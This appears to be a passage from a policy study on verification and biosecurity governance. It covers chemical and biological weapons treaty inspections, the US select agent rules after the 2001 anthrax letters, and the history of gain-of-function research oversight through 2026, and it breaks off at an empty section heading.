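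Early in 1992 some countries still opposed routine inspection of plants that make unscheduled chemicals. The negotiators agreed that these inspections would start in the treaty's fourth year unless the members decided otherwise. The delay let those countries see how other inspections worked, and by June 1999 they supported going ahead. The delay did little harm because companies had to declare these plants from the start.

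Early inspections had a good record of protecting trade secrets. Jack Brock of the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, testified about them at a House Committee on Government Reform hearing, published as *The Biological Weapon Convention* (2000). His staff had visited seven US companies that had hosted inspections. All seven were satisfied that they had protected their secrets by screening documents and covering equipment, and none had suffered bad publicity. The companies reported costs of about $6,000 to $107,000 per inspection, compared with a government estimate of $54,000, though they had calculated them in different ways. Brock noted that seven companies make a small sample. Since none of them was hiding a weapon, their experience shows that companies could tolerate inspections but not whether inspections would detect a weapon.

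### What the biological protocol would have required

In 1991 the members of the biological treaty asked a group of experts whether any checks on compliance were feasible. The experts concluded that some measures would strengthen the treaty, and negotiations on a protocol began in 1995. In March 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, offered a compromise text with three main elements:

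- Declarations. Each country would report every year on biodefence work, high-containment laboratories, work with listed pathogens and toxins, and certain production plants.
- Visits without an accusation. International staff would visit declared sites picked at random, which the text called transparency visits. They could also make clarification visits to settle questions about a declaration.
- Investigations. A member that suspected a violation could ask for an investigation of a site or of a suspicious outbreak of disease.

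The drug industry's US association, the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), accepted declarations and investigations but opposed visits made without an accusation. It thought these visits endangered trade secrets and companies' reputations more than they helped security. The Federation of American Scientists thought the protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention could not work without such visits. *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, August 2000), a joint paper by members of both groups, sets out the two positions.

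Drug companies had a stronger case on trade secrets than chemical companies did. At the September 2000 hearing, Commerce Department official Roger Majak said that a chemical company can often protect its secret by hiding a catalyst or a production technique. A biotechnology company's secret may be an organism's genetic material, and anyone who took a sample could grow more of it. Majak therefore ruled out sampling. Comparing inputs with outputs does not work either, because microbes multiply. He added that false alarms were more likely than at chemical plants, since breweries and bakeries use the same kind of equipment as weapons makers.

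The two sides still agreed on a good deal in their joint paper. Both wanted US law to let a plant's own managers decide what visitors could see. They also wanted companies to approve any declaration about their plants and to comment on proposed inspectors. They hoped these protections would make industry more willing to support a protocol.

### What the trial visits found

Rosenberg (2001), in *Allergic Reaction*, counts 12 trial visits that countries other than the United States reported during the negotiations. Half of them involved more than one country or foreign observers. All 12 reports concluded that visits would strengthen the treaty and that companies could protect confidential information. Rosenberg was an advocate of the protocol and a co-author of the joint paper, but company staff who had taken part told Mathews much the same. They said an occasional visit would be no problem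 compared with the frequent inspections they already had from drug and safety regulators.

These trials were a weaker test than the chemical ones. There were fewer of them, and unlike the chemical negotiators, the participants had not met to compare results by March 2000. Companies that agree to host a trial are also likely to be the least worried about inspection. Most importantly, no host was trying to conceal weapons work, so the trials are good evidence about secrecy and cost but poor evidence about whether visitors would detect cheating.

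The United States submitted no official trial reports, though its Defense Department had held a trial visit at a vaccine plant in October 1995. An official said the visit had underlined the "unique challenges" of biology. Donald Mahley, the chief US negotiator, later told Congress that the government had held no official trials at drug companies because publishing the results would have given one company's information to its competitors (House Committee on Government Reform, *Biological Weapons Convention Protocols*, 2001). However, governments had reported about 70 trials in the chemical industry, where companies also have competitors.

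### Why the United States rejected the text

On 25 July 2001 Mahley told the negotiators in Geneva that the United States could not support the protocol and that no change to the text would make it work. According to the US State Department's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), his main reason was the number of places where somebody could make a biological weapon. The United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, and they kept changing. Countries would declare only a few, and inspectors would visit only a sample of those. He said that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not produce useful, accurate or complete information.

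Mahley had other objections. Even a plant's total capacity could reveal the size of its market to competitors, and rivals might make false accusations. The United States had the largest biodefence programme that any participant had described, so it had the most military secrets to lose. Some countries also wanted the protocol to end the Australia Group, in which like-minded governments coordinate export controls on materials useful for weapons.

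Edward Lacey, a State Department official, had made the technical case to Congress two weeks earlier. He said a useful chemical arsenal takes many tons of agent, but a comparable biological one takes pounds, which someone could make in a small room in an ordinary building. A violator could also remove the evidence before inspectors arrived.

Supporters replied that the visits could be useful without catching cheats. James Leonard, a former US disarmament ambassador, told the same hearing that a government planning a weapons programme could not be sure of escaping discovery and would probably stay out of the protocol. Rosenberg cites Douglas MacEachin, formerly the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, who thought such a government would prefer to hide its programme in a commercial plant, where it could buy equipment without attracting attention. If the plant had to accept visits, the government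 would move the work somewhere secret, at greater cost and risk.

Both sides could be right about the visits, as an invented example shows. Suppose a country has 10,000 relevant sites, declares 100 of them and receives five random visits a year to the declared sites. Inspectors would never visit the other 99%, which was Mahley's point. But a weapons programme inside a declared plant would have a 5% chance of a visit each year, or about 40% over ten years, and a cautious government might not take that risk. The protocol was therefore nearly useless for finding a hidden laboratory but moderately useful for keeping weapons work out of declared plants, the most convenient cover.

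The US government had accepted that more modest aim for years. In September 2000, Mahley told Congress that the United States had never expected the protocol to make the treaty verifiable and wanted greater openness about activities that could be misused. It is odd that ten months later he put such weight on the protocol's inability to uncover cheating. He was more consistent in arguing that the remaining benefit was too small to justify the risks, but that depended on the size of the risks, which the United States had done little to measure.

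### Did the drug industry defeat the protocol?

At a press conference the same day, Mahley denied that lobbying by drug companies had decided the matter (US State Department's *Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001)). He would have had reason to deny it whether or not it was true, but there is better evidence for his claim: the government rejected more than the industry had opposed. PhRMA had accepted declarations and investigations, and could have accepted a protocol limited to them. Mahley's objections to the declarations came from the government's own view of biology and biodefence.

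The industry had more influence on the draft. Mahley told Congress that his team had consulted drug companies regularly since the talks began and had used their views to form US positions. By Rosenberg's account, the United States won a ban on sampling during visits and host-country control over access, and tried to exempt all production plants except vaccine makers from having to be declared. She complains that US officials first demanded these limits and then criticised the text for covering too little.

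Rosenberg also argues that officials encouraged the industry's objections and used them to hide their own policy concerns. She could not prove that motive, but the industry's behaviour in the last year fits her account better than one of relentless lobbying. PhRMA declined an invitation to testify in September 2000, and she describes the drug and biotechnology associations in 2001 as "lying low".

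The protocol might have failed even without the US rejection. Rosenberg notes that China, Cuba, Iran, Libya and Pakistan had significant objections to the text, which needed every country's consent.

### Why one negotiation succeeded

The difference between chemistry and biology helps explain why one inspection system was built and the other abandoned. Inspectors can recognise a plant that makes nerve-agent ingredients and count tonnes, but biology is harder to inspect. European governments knew this and still wanted the biological protocol. Inspecting declared chemical plants has limits too. In October 2026 Britain told the OPCW's governing council that Russia, a treaty member, had repeatedly used nerve agents called Novichoks (FCDO's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*). Routine visits would not reveal a secret state programme of that kind.

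Mathews put more weight on preparation. His account of the chemical companies' initial alarm shows that early hostility need not last. But the timing of consultation cannot be the whole explanation, because US officials consulted drug companies from the start of the protocol talks, which failed more than six years later. The drug companies lacked experience of trial visits followed by a joint review of the results. Governments may also have held so many chemical trials because they already wanted a treaty, in which case the trials were partly a sign of political will as well as a cause of success. Rosenberg thinks political will was decisive. George H. W. Bush pushed hard for the chemical treaty as vice-president and president, and nobody of his rank did the same for the protocol.

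The two industries also expected different gains and losses. Diplomats told Mathews, who took no side on the point, that chemical companies saw the treaty as a way to repair a tarnished reputation. Those companies also had a commercial reason to support it. Members stopped supplying Schedule 1 chemicals to countries outside the treaty in 1997 and stopped trading Schedule 2 chemicals with them in April 2000, so a company whose government stayed out would lose customers. Drug companies saw themselves as healers whose reputation needed no repair, and Tóth's text contained only guidelines on exports. They would have risked their most valuable organisms for little in return.

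This last difference best explains why US drug companies resisted visits. The US government's doubts about detection and its biodefence secrets best explain the final decision. More trials could have reduced the companies' fears, but they would have done less to change the minds of officials who believed that no inspection could work.

### The treaties and AI

The OPCW has a standing Scientific Advisory Board, whose experts give technical advice to the director-general. The board recommended a temporary working group on AI, which began in January 2025, more than two years after a drug-discovery company reported that its software could also design highly toxic molecules. Experts from Australia, South Korea, South Africa and Austria lead the group's four subgroups (OPCW, 2026). The group heard outside speakers, received money from the European Union and the United States, and held its second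 meeting in Shanghai.

The group's final report, OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), appeared in March. It found that AI tools for planning how to make a molecule could reduce the skill and time needed to produce a toxic one. The group paid particular attention to automated laboratories that people can run remotely, because these may remove some of the signs inspectors use to recognise weapons work. AI could also help the OPCW read companies' declarations and spot inconsistencies, provided that people made the final judgements. The group recommended regular contact with the companies and universities that develop automated laboratories, and exercises to test realistic uses. It also wanted the OPCW to share warning signs of misuse with member countries. It concluded that no single assessment would be enough because AI changes so quickly.

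The biological treaty has no equivalent board. In February 2024 IAP, a network of the world's science academies, tested the idea by bringing 38 experts from 32 countries to Trieste to advise on AI as though they were such a board (IAP, 2024). They too called for continuous review. The treaty's members have been discussing scientific advice, compliance and verification in a working group they set up in 2022 (CBW Events, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2026). At its ninth session, in August 2026, the group spent much of its time in small private meetings and adopted only a short procedural report. It had one session left to agree on recommendations before its December deadline (CBW Events, *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections*, 2026).

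### The five questions applied to both treaties

Governments consulted industry in both negotiations, but the US list of stakeholders for the protocol was short. When asked about private stakeholders, Mahley named the Defense Department and the drug industry. Lacey included university laboratories, brewers and yogurt makers among the places that could be misused, and a broad system of declarations would have affected them too.

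Chemical companies met the negotiators five years before the text was final, early enough to change it. Drug companies could also influence the protocol from the start, but there were no agreed results from trial inspections, so their fears and the officials' assurances went largely untested.

Governments made the decisions in both cases, and companies had no vote. The negotiators worked by consensus, so one government could stop the protocol on its own.

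Managed access protected trade secrets well in the early chemical inspections, and Tóth's text went further by barring samples during visits. Military secrets were a harder problem because officials could not say publicly which ones a visit would expose, so outsiders could not judge whether the danger justified rejecting the text.

The US government estimated that inspections cost the first chemical companies inspected tens of thousands of dollars each on average. The first ten inspections hosted by the Commerce Department found no violations. Inspections may also have kept some governments from using commercial plants as cover for weapons programs. Rejecting the biological treaty's inspection protocol spared drug companies these visits, but left the treaty with voluntary reports, national intelligence and the option of complaining to the UN Security Council.

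## The US select agent rules after the 2001 anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001, a few months after the United States rejected inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, somebody sent anthrax spores through the US mail. Twenty-two people fell ill, and five of them died. Congress responded with background checks and criminal penalties for people who handle dangerous pathogens. The resulting Federal Select Agent Program covers "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that the government lists as a potentially severe threat to people, animals or plants. It is one of the few biosecurity programs whose burden researchers have tried to measure.

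### The 1996 law

A mail order for plague bacteria led to the select agent programme. Morse (2015) recounts in *Pathogen Security* that in May 1995 an Ohio man named Larry Wayne Harris ordered three vials from a supplier of microbes. Harris had microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, and he used a false letterhead to pass off his home as a laboratory. The supplier's staff grew suspicious when he rang to complain about the wait and described his planned experiments. Police found the vials unopened in his car. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud because no law had barred him from buying the bacteria.

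Morse worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), and co-chaired the federal committee that looked for a remedy. Its members came from a dozen agencies, including the FBI and the Army, which was represented by its infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. In April 1996, Congress put the committee's framework into an anti-terrorism law that also required officials to keep the agents available for legitimate research. When the CDC published a draft rule that June, the American Society for Microbiology asked more than 11,000 of its members for comments, and the CDC adopted many of their suggestions.

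The 1997 rule covered 42 agents and toxins, but a laboratory had to register only if it sent or received them. After the anthrax letters, the FBI asked the CDC which laboratories held the strain in the envelopes. The CDC could not give a complete answer because a laboratory that had kept anthrax for years without shipping any did not have to register.

### How the programme works

Two laws closed that gap. The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 set a penalty of up to ten years in prison for possessing any biological agent or toxin without a peaceful justification. It also barred "restricted persons" from handling listed agents. Restricted persons include fugitives, users of illegal drugs, people with serious criminal convictions, people a court has committed to a mental institution, and most nationals of countries the United States designates as supporters of terrorism. A second law, in 2002,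 made laboratories register the agents they possess and gave officials the power to inspect.

A laboratory that wants to work with a listed agent now has to do the following:

1. Register with the CDC or, for many animal and plant diseases, with the Department of Agriculture.
2. Submit the name and fingerprints of everyone who needs access, so that the FBI can check them.
3. Write plans for security, safety and emergencies, and admit inspectors.
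4. Get approval for each transfer, and report any theft, loss or release.

According to the Federal Select Agent Program, 230 institutions were registered in 2024, 36% of them academic and 17% commercial. Inspectors made 196 visits that year. About 8,900 people held a current clearance, and the programme denied access to 18 people.

### Who advises on the list

When deciding which agents to list, the Department of Health and Human Services must weigh an agent's effect on health, how it spreads and whether treatments or vaccines exist. The Department of Agriculture also considers economic damage and trade. Both must review their lists at least every two years. They consider public comments and advice from a technical committee of federal employees, which the Federal Advisory Committee Act does not cover.

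The Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024) describes the most recent review of the list. In March 2020 the CDC asked for views on the list, and 325 of 335 commenters wanted it to drop one or more species of *Brucella*, bacteria that infect livestock and sometimes people. State veterinarians and livestock associations later added that the rules were holding back better tests. The committee discussed the comments at seven meetings that year. The CDC proposed the removal in January 2024, and it took effect in January 2025, almost five years after the request for comments, even though hardly anyone had opposed it.

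The CDC did not always follow the majority of commenters. Nine of ten opposed putting Nipah virus, which kills at least 40% of the people it infects, in the list's top security tier. The CDC did so anyway, noting that every laboratory registered for Nipah already met the top tier's security standards for another agent. It had also proposed removing the bacteria that make botulinum toxin from that tier while leaving the toxin in, and nine of 14 commenters agreed. Three objected that laboratories would struggle to tell which rules applied at each step of an experiment. The CDC accepted their objection and kept the bacteria in the top tier, although it thought that the bacteria alone did not meet the tier's criteria. This is a sensible way to use comments, since learning about a practical problem that officials had missed is more useful than knowing how many commenters support a proposal.

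### The insider problem and the 2010 panel

The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who had worked at the Army's Fort Detrick laboratory for 30 years, sent the anthrax letters. He died in 2008 before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the evidence. If the FBI was right, the checks that Congress created in 2001 and 2002 would probably not have stopped him, because they cover convictions and similar facts in a person's past. The finding was also awkward for the consultation, because Ivins's laboratory had been represented on the committee that designed the first rules, which were meant to keep pathogens away from outsiders like Harris.

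Better stock records do not solve the problem, because a scientist could take a trace of a culture and grow more without changing the number of vials in the freezer. The Fort Detrick laboratory's inventory records were also poor enough that it halted its select agent research in February 2009, as the Federation of American Scientists reported in *USAMRIID Suspends Select Agent Research*.

In July 2010 President Obama set up the Federal Experts Security Advisory Panel, with experts from 15 federal departments, agencies and offices, to advise on security. Its *Recommendations Concerning the Select Agent Program* (2010) explains that more than 60 government specialists in science, public health, law enforcement and intelligence scored all 82 listed agents against 20 criteria. At the time, the same controls applied to every agent, and an earlier advisory board had complained that this made work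 on the less dangerous ones needlessly hard. The panel proposed a top group, called Tier 1, for the agents an attacker could use to do the most damage, such as anthrax, smallpox and Ebola. It also proposed removing 25 entries from the list in whole or in part.

In 2012, HHS and the Department of Agriculture placed 13 agents and toxins in a new category, Tier 1. Laboratories that hold them need three physical barriers, an intrusion alarm and a known response time for guards. To reduce the risk from insiders, laboratories must assess staff before and after granting them access, and brief them every year on how to recognise and report suspicious behaviour.

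The panel was cautious about psychological screening and wanted evidence that any behavioural test worked before the government adopted it. Even a test that wrongly flagged 1% of the people who now have clearance would put about 89 scientists under suspicion.

### What the rules cost

Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) made the main attempt to measure how much the rules hindered research, in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*. They compared research on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002, using *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules do not cover, as a control. They measured efficiency as the number of research papers per million dollars of US research funding. The last column is calculated from their figures.

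| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Dias and colleagues reported that select agent research had become roughly two to five times as expensive. However, research on the control, *Klebsiella*, also became more expensive. If the same factors raised costs equally for anthrax and Ebola research, the remaining increase is a factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola.

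The rules may not explain even those smaller figures. Funding for this research grew sharply after 2001, and a sudden increase in money can go to buildings, equipment and new staff years before it produces papers. Morse adds that the study did not consider what kind of research the money funded, the rising price of laboratory animals, or the growing share of salaries that universities charged to grants. He worked for the regulator, but these objections are reasonable. The rules also poorly explain the study's finding that collaboration with foreign scientists on anthrax shrank only in work that did not require live, virulent bacteria, since they should have affected that work least.

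Interviews make it more likely that the rules caused part of the increase. Elizabeth Casman, a co-author of the study, said researchers complained of overwhelming paperwork and of spending research money on guards and cameras (Grant, in *Biosecurity laws hobble research*). Lisa Hensley, a virologist at Fort Detrick, said getting into a high-containment laboratory took her about a month in 1998 but newcomers six to nine months by 2010. Some of that delay came from the Army's own, stricter rules.

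Dias and colleagues found that the field had more papers, authors and institutions after 2002, though scientists also left it faster than before. Most likely, the rules made each project slower and more expensive while new money paid for more projects. The study cannot show how large these effects were.

For *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis* (2018), Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues interviewed people from universities, public health laboratories and companies. Some institutions had cut staff and visiting scientists to save on security, and others had given up select agent work. The team found little or no quantitative data on these indirect effects and could not say how common they were. Still, in a survey that Morse cites, 93% of investigators said that the government should regulate these agents, and they rated the background check as the most effective part of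 the rules.

One clear early mistake was listing the fungus that causes Valley fever, a lung disease common in Arizona. The Scientist's *Select agent security clearance stymies research* describes laboratories that destroyed patients' samples because sending them to a researcher had become too burdensome. The 2010 panel recommended removing the fungus from the list, and the government did so.

### What the rules may have prevented

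Harris could not easily repeat his order today. A supplier would have to refuse an unregistered buyer, and possessing the vials without a peaceful reason would be a crime. Laboratories reported no thefts between 2004 and 2010 or in 2024. In the earlier period, the only confirmed loss in 3,412 shipments was a sample of the Valley fever fungus, which the FBI believed a shipping company had destroyed.

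This record is reassuring but weak evidence that the rules work. Nobody collected comparable reports before the rules, and the theft of a trace of a culture may go unnoticed. Attacks are also too rare for their number to show whether the rules work. If a fatal anthrax attack would happen once in 30 years on average without the rules, there would still be about a 43% chance of 25 years without one.

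The rules also secure some agents better than others. Smallpox no longer exists in nature, so guarding the remaining stocks secures nearly all of the virus. The bacteria that cause anthrax and plague still occur in soil and animals, and a trained person could isolate them without access to a registered laboratory.

The number of facilities has fallen from more than 400 at the end of 2012 to 230 in 2024, and the number of people with clearance from about 13,200 to 8,900. This leaves fewer people who could steal a pathogen, but also fewer who know how to work with one in an outbreak.

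### What a list can and cannot do

A list of agents lets scientists, inspectors and judges tell whether a given vial is covered. That certainty is necessary because people can go to prison for breaking the rules. The list also lets the government build a register, which the FBI lacked in 2001.

The weakness of the select agent list is that it identifies organisms by name, while the danger comes from what they can do. The rules cover synthetic genetic material that can produce an infectious listed virus or that encodes the toxic form of a listed toxin. According to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, they leave out other sequences of concern, and there is a separate dispute over which of those sequences DNA suppliers should check. Officials have also added specific laboratory-made viruses to the list, such as the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus in 2005 and, in 2021, versions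 of the COVID-19 virus carrying genes that make the original SARS virus dangerous.

Each addition covers only the organism officials thought of. If someone gave a harmless species a dangerous trait, or built a new genome that matched no listed species, the programme would not cover the result until officials added it. The ten-year penalty for possession without a peaceful purpose would still apply, but nobody would have to register the organism or admit inspectors beforehand. When a commenter urged the CDC to replace the list with a system based on risk, the agency replied that the law requires a list. The 2026 White House policy on high-risk research is not bound by that law and is based on the outcome of an experiment instead.

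Agents also tend to stay on the list. Wells, Grisham and Parker (2025), in *Trimming tiers*, point out that the government has never published criteria for removal. Listing makes research more expensive, which slows the work that might justify removal, such as developing a good vaccine. They prefer the approach of the US endangered species list, where officials use the same criteria to add and remove species.

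### The five questions

The government consulted working microbiologists widely in 1996 but relied more on its own staff later. The National Academies' *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) called for an advisory committee that included outside researchers. The advisory panel created in 2010 had only federal members, although it heard from several regulated laboratories. After accidents at federal laboratories in 2014, a White House committee sought a wider range of views for the National Science and Technology Council's *Fast Track Action Committee Report* (2015).

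Scientists could comment on a draft in 1996, but Congress passed the PATRIOT Act about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which left little time to consult anyone. The 2010 panel improved on this by releasing its advice in June 2011, before the draft rule, so laboratories could see what changes to expect.

The health and agriculture secretaries decided what the list included and could reject the panel's advice. For example, the panel recommended against listing the SARS virus, but HHS (2012) added it.

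Because its members all came from the federal government, the panel could use secret information. In November 2010 it left botulinum toxin out of Tier 1. Seven weeks later it reversed that decision after hearing more from the intelligence agencies, and outside scientists had no way to judge whether the new information justified the change. The members had no commercial stake in the rules, though some of their departments ran laboratories that the rules covered.

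The rules made research on listed agents slower and probably more expensive. They closed the route that Harris used, but nobody knows how many thefts or attacks they prevented. In 2009, the National Academies called for regular evaluation of the programme. In 2025, Wells and colleagues wrote that the government still had no mechanism for judging whether the rules reduce risk.

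## Gain-of-function research: from the 2011 bird flu papers to the 2026 prohibition

The select agent rules control who may hold a dangerous organism but do much less to restrict how a scientist may alter it. Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger property. Much of it is harmless, such as making bacteria produce insulin. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* describes the kind that worries governments as altering an infectious agent or toxin so that it causes disease more readily, spreads more easily or infects new hosts. Scientists do this to predict how viruses will evolve and to design vaccines before an outbreak. But the research could itself cause an outbreak if the altered organism escaped or somebody copied the method.

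For twenty years the US government sought advice on gain-of-function research from advisory boards, public symposia and contractors, and each time it kept funding at least some of the work under review. In July 2026 it prohibited federal funding for the most dangerous kind, and the official documents contain no sign that it consulted an outside board or the public first.

### The Fink report and the advisory board

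In 2001, Australian scientists trying to develop a contraceptive for mice reported that they had accidentally made a mousepox virus that could kill vaccinated animals. The result raised the question of whether someone could alter a human virus in the same way. The National Academies set up a committee under Gerald Fink, a geneticist at the Whitehead Institute, to suggest how to reduce misuse of biology without stifling research.

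The committee's report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), known as the Fink report, listed seven kinds of "experiments of concern": those that would make a vaccine ineffective, give a pathogen resistance to useful drugs, make it more harmful, make it spread more easily, change the species it infects, help it escape detection, or make it usable as a weapon. The committee recommended that informed scientists discuss such experiments before anyone did them or published them in full, and that the local biosafety committees set up under the recombinant DNA rules do the first review. It also called for a national board to advise the government. It did not propose banning any of the experiments.

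The health department created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity in 2004. NIH's *About NSABB* lists the fields of expertise on the board in 2012, including microbiology, public health, plant health, law enforcement, national security and scientific publishing. The board had up to 25 voting members, plus non-voting members from 15 federal agencies. Its charter, in NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*, followed the usual rules for federal advisory committees, including the rules on closed sessions, where the outside scientists could hear classified briefings. The board advised the health secretary and, in practice, journals, but it could not stop an experiment or a publication.

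In 2005 the board reviewed two papers on the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus at short notice and supported publishing them.

### Two papers and a reversal

The H5N1 bird flu virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. In 2011 two NIH-funded teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, each made a laboratory version that could spread between mammals through the air. The researchers hoped that health officials could use the results to spot dangerous changes in wild viruses early. Critics feared a laboratory accident, or that somebody would follow the published method.

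The government asked the board for advice on the manuscripts, which had been submitted to *Science* and *Nature*. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. It hoped that public health officials and scientists with a good reason could still get the full text, but government officials could not find a lawful way to arrange this. US export law exempts research that anyone can read, but not a paper that goes only to selected foreigners. The journals therefore had to choose between publishing everything and publishing almost nothing of use.

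Flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to pause this kind of work, and Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that they held to the pause until January 2013. In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought 22 people to Geneva, including both authors. Most were flu specialists, and the group favoured full publication after a delay.

The advisory board met again behind closed doors on 29 and 30 March 2012. Its members read revised manuscripts, questioned Fouchier and Kawaoka in person and heard a classified briefing from intelligence officials. They then voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 votes to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. The board said the revised papers did not appear to give information that would immediately enable misuse. It also cited new evidence that knowing the mutations could help countries watch for dangerous strains.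 Fouchier and Kawaoka had also made clear that their viruses were less deadly to the test animals than early reports had suggested.

These were good reasons to reconsider, but nobody outside the room could judge how much the secret briefing had contributed. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist who had voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained to NIH that the organisers had chosen speakers who favoured publication. Because the meeting was closed, the public could not check his complaint. The different outcomes in Geneva and at the board also show how much it matters who is invited. The flu specialists in Geneva agreed in two days, while a third of the board, which included security and public health experts, still opposed publishing one paper after hearing the same authors.

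Both papers appeared by June 2012, although Fouchier first had to get an export licence from the Dutch government. Withholding a few pages could have reduced the risk only a little, because the viruses already existed when the board first saw the manuscripts and many flu scientists had heard about the results. The US government sensibly concluded that it should intervene before paying for an experiment.

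In March 2012 the US government told funding agencies to review their own projects on 15 dangerous agents for seven types of result. In February 2013 it released a draft policy that would give universities and other institutions a share of the reviewing. It also released a special funding review for bird flu experiments. According to The Scientist's *Dangerous Research Regs Released*, the draft drew 38 comments from institutions and researchers. The final version, released in September 2014, required federally funded scientists to alert their institutions to possible dual-use concerns.

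### The funding pause of 2014 and the studies it allowed

Several accidents in federal laboratories came to light in the summer of 2014. Staff at the CDC had mishandled anthrax and sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. Two days after officials released details of the anthrax investigation, NIH dismissed 11 of the advisory board's 23 members by email. Two of them told Reuters that they had received no warning (Begley and Morgan, 2014). The government would soon need outside advice, and the dismissed members included people who had argued over the bird flu papers.

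In October 2014 the White House stopped new funding for gain-of-function experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The pause affected 21 projects, and NIH later let ten of them continue. Officials said the pause would last until the government had a policy. To develop one, the advisory board would draft recommendations, a contractor would study risks and benefits, and the National Academies would hold public symposia.

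Experts disagreed enormously about the size of the risk. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the physician Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of such work in one laboratory carried a chance of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 of starting a pandemic. At those rates, ten laboratories working for ten years would have a chance of about 1% to 10%. Fouchier replied that modern precautions made a pandemic from his work far rarer than once in 33 billion years. Both sides multiplied together the probabilities that somebody becomes infected, that the infection goes unnoticed, and that it spreads. Nobody had good data on any of these steps, and modest differences at each one multiplied into a vast difference in the final estimate.

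NIH hired Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, to study the question, and the firm completed a report of about 1,000 pages in 2016. It found laboratory accident records too poor to estimate the absolute risk, so it compared altered viruses with their natural versions. Most experiments added little risk by that measure, but a few, such as making a coronavirus more transmissible, could add a good deal. The report did not settle the dispute between Lipsitch and Fouchier, but it helped officials decide which experiments to scrutinize, since a reviewer can identify the worrying ones without knowing exactly how dangerous they are.

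The National Academies held symposia in December 2014 and March 2016, and the advisory board discussed its drafts in public. In May 2016 the board concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight, namely experiments that could be expected to produce a pathogen both highly transmissible among people and highly virulent. The board added that some studies should not go ahead because their benefits could not justify their risks, and it preferred to identify these case by case.

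In December 2017, three years after the pause began, the health department adopted a review framework along these lines. The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017) reports that NIH lifted the pause and added a layer of review before the final funding decision. Reviewers had to consider, among other things, whether a safer method could answer the same question and whether the laboratory could do the work safely.

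By 2021 the department had reviewed three projects. Few projects may have been dangerous enough to qualify, or too few may have reached the reviewers, because a project was reviewed only if the agency that wanted to fund it referred it. The department also did not publish the reviewers' names. NIH had not referred a grant that supported work on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, the Chinese city where COVID-19 first appeared. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether the pandemic started in a laboratory, but the grant made it hard to defend a system that relied on agencies to refer their own projects. The three years of consultation had produced a careful definition, but the process for applying it was weak.

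### The 2024 policy and the 2025 executive order

The advisory board returned to the subject in 2022. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) report in *The New York Times* that its draft proposed extending review to work on pathogens with low fatality rates. COVID-19 kills a small share of the people it infects, but it spreads so well that it has killed millions. The board also discussed software that could work out how to make a pathogen spread faster. Lipsitch, who submitted comments with colleagues, thought the draft made important advances but left much unaddressed.

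The White House consulted the wider research community in 2023 and issued its policy in May 2024. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) describes the final rules as narrower than the 2023 proposal, to which many scientists had objected. The rules still increased the number of studies that needed special review. The policy referred to "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential", a term that the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health notes was meant to be less vague than gain-of-function. It required the closest scrutiny for work on extinct pathogens and also covered harm to plants and animals. Lipsitch told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that he gave the policy an A minus but was disappointed that the public would not learn much about the risky projects. He had criticized the old system, so his grade suggests that consultation had improved the text.

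The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025 but never did. On 5 May, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. The order ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China, suspended it elsewhere and gave the White House science office 120 days to write a replacement policy. It also called for a new policy on screening DNA orders. Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, while other scientists warned that its vague wording could stop low-risk studies with high potential benefits.

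NIH acted before a replacement policy was in place. Its first notice, which the University of Maine reproduces in part, used the order's definition: work that makes an agent cause disease more readily or spread more easily, and that could have significant consequences for society. NIH told every grant holder to check their own research, and in June its *Implementation Update* (2025) added steps for terminating or suspending projects.

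NIH suspended 40 projects, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a *Science* news story. About half involved tuberculosis, which few scientists regard as a likely cause of a sudden pandemic because it spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics. Others studied antibodies against deadly viruses without using the pathogens directly. NIH has since paused at least several more. The order's definition required a possibility of significant harm to society, so these suspensions suggest that officials applied it loosely. The July 2026 policy keeps most of the order's wording, so this could happen again.

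### What the July 2026 policy prohibits

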